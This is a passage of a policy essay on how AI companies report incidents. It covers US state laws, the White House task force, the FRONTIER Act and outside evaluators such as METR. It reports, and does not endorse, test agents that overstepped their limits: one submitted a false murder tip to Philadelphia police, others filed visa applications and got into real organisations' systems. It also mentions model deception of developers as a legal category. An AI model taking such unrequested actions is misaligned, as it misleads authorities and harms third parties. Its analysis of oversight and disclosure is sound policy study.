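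These duties cover only the worst events. The two states count theft of a model's weights or loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it in California unless the models' behaviour counted as deception under the law. Most of what the public knows about incidents at AI companies therefore comes from voluntary disclosure or from outsiders.

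Whether companies report also depends on when the deadline starts. In California the 15 days run from the day the company discovers the incident, so a company that never reads its test records has nothing to report. New York's deadline can start earlier, when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but the company still has to learn those facts. An AI company may therefore prefer not to look for incidents, like the factory owners who avoid environmental audits.

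States have tried to make reports less damaging to the companies that file them. California exempts the reports from public records requests, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, and its officials must consider trade secrets before passing them to other agencies. But the exemption does not stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it, a protection that pilots get from use immunity. The Attorney General may share the reports it receives from covered employees, and the Office of Emergency Services may share those it receives from companies. The law permits the two offices to compare reports but does not require it, and a comparison would reveal any incident that an employee had reported and the company had not.

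Large developers must also send both states a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are due even when nothing has gone wrong, and give the states some basis for judging whether an incident report is missing. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

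Neither California nor New York has published a count of reports. California's Office of Emergency Services will produce its first summary on or after 1 January 2027, and New York's office will follow a year later. Both will combine and anonymise the information. The first total could well be zero because the threshold for an incident is so high.

### The White House and Congress

The US federal government began demanding reports in October 2026, without a new law. On 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement included no details of penalties or enforcement.

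A week later, the task force formally began 120 days of work, ending in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence official, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force did not discuss new rules at its first meeting. It builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which President Trump calls "morally binding".

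The White House asks AI companies to report far more than the states do, since "incidents involving their models" has no threshold of injury or damage, but its request has less legal force. It has other kinds of power over the companies, including government contracts, and a company might reasonably fear displeasing the White House more than a $1 million fine.

That power can also discourage reports. The task force made its announcement after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, and it publicly described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent". If companies conclude that the government will treat those that report their own incidents much like those it catches, *D* moves closer to *F*. In the earlier example, if disclosure cost $50 million instead of $30 million, the company would disclose only if *q* were above 50%.

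Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that hid an incident for 60 days could owe $60 million, which in the example would raise *F* from $100 million to $160 million and lower the threshold from 30% to 19%. The summary also lists loss of control as an incident without mentioning injury, so the bill may cover more events than the state laws do.

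As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. It targeted laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revision is not yet public. The bill is still in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

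Anthropic has drafted a rival bill that would also send incident reports to the Department of Commerce and override some state laws on reporting, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. A company may want a single recipient simply to save paperwork. But having only one also leaves fewer officials who might act on a report, and if that recipient loses interest, nobody else has a duty to read it.

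### Recipients that cannot punish

Aviation safety reporting worked better once pilots could report to a body that could not discipline them. AI companies have three rough equivalents of that body, which differ mostly in how much they can learn without the company's help.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news coverage. It names the companies involved and offers them no secrecy or leniency, so a company gains little by submitting an incident. The database is mainly useful to researchers looking for patterns in incidents that are already public. It can help keep those incidents from being forgotten, but it does little to make companies' undisclosed incidents more likely to become public.

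The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, arranged in 2025 for its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. A company that reports there avoids publicity and may get a useful warning in return. But the information goes to its direct competitors and not to the public or the people harmed. The company also has little reason to expect that its rivals will report as much as it does.

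Outside evaluators who work within AI companies can find incidents themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* announced an agreement with METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR could read transcripts (records of what a model did) from outside the period of the incidents it was investigating, and Anthropic's employees had permission to share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and either side could decline to extend it.

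In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

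There is some evidence that an evaluator's presence brings incidents to light. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting material to show METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and then found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic checked its own work more carefully when METR was about to read it, so METR did not have to find the incident or threaten anyone.

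Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An outside evaluator could not easily repeat a search of that size, so in practice even a well-placed evaluator depends on the company's tools and on staff who tell it where to look.

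This makes it important that staff are free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who dealt with METR, may make his former colleagues less open with evaluators. Anthropic's explicit permission for staff to share confidential information should help, though it doesn't prove that managers will welcome what staff say.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to tell the government within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. This would connect evaluators, who can find problems, to the government, which can stop them. Evaluators could decide whether to report lesser problems, which is probably wise, because staff may speak less freely to someone who must report everything to a regulator.

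### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Nobody had asked it to deceive the police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

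The tip ended up among the site's spam and never reached an investigator. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* and the other reports allow a fairly full timeline:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An Anthropic test model submits a visa application on the State Department's website |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests |
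| August | The test model submits 19 more visa applications |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the false tip and stops the test |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic tells the White House task force; the police and then Anthropic publish accounts |

ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. The police say they were notified on 7 October and met Anthropic the next day.

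The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By their dates, the notice came 81 days after the tip. Anthropic did not know about the incident for the first 72 days and took the other nine to report it. Most of the delay therefore came from not noticing the incident, which a stricter reporting deadline would not have fixed.

Even so, the nine days are a useful test of the laws. The false tip physically harmed nobody and was not a critical safety incident, so neither state's deadline would have applied. If it had been a critical safety incident, Anthropic would have met California's deadline of 13 October by six days. It would have missed New York's deadline of 1 October by about six days if that state's law had been in force. The White House demanded immediate disclosure only after Anthropic had told the police.

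It is harder to explain why Anthropic disclosed the tip. The police had not noticed it, and the model had left the name and contact fields blank, so *q* looks very low. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company believes in being transparent about what its models do and wants to publish such reports more often. That may be the main reason, but the company also had practical reasons to be open.

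Anthropic had already published its July and September findings, so a leak about incidents it had left out would have cast doubt on everything it had said before. METR had access to Anthropic's transcripts and could talk to its staff. Anthropic had signed the White House accord in September, and in the same month OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its own models (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Each of these raises the chance that a hidden incident comes out (*q*) or the damage to the company if it does (*F*), or lowers the harm from disclosing (*D*) by making disclosure more ordinary. Public evidence can't show which of them mattered, or whether Anthropic would have reported without any of them.

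Anthropic told the affected agencies first, then the White House and the public. It planned to leave out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the police announced the incident in a press release on the morning of 9 October, before Anthropic's report appeared. A State Department official also described the visa applications to Axios. Once a company tells a victim, it no longer controls what becomes public, so a cautious company has a reason to delay telling victims.

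An insider channel would probably have changed little because, as far as the public accounts show, no employee knew about the tip until 28 September. It might have shortened the last nine days if managers had wanted to keep the tip quiet, but there is no sign that they did.

A way for the police to reach the company might have helped more. If Anthropic's test agents had been required to give a company contact address on every form they filled in, an agency that received a strange submission could have written back within days. In Philadelphia, this would have worked only if somebody had read the spam, but it might have worked at the State Department, which received 20 incomplete visa applications through one form.

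Faster sharing of minor incidents might have prevented some of these incidents. The first visa application came in May and the other 19 in August. If Anthropic had spotted the first and restricted how test models used real government forms, it would probably have prevented the rest. OpenAI's agents also interacted with government websites in unexpected ways, including the SEC's and the Census Bureau's. Neither company had a legal duty to tell the other, and a model filling in the wrong form looks trivial to whoever finds it first. A body that collected such cases from every company, as NASA does from airlines, could have noticed the same mistake happening in several places.
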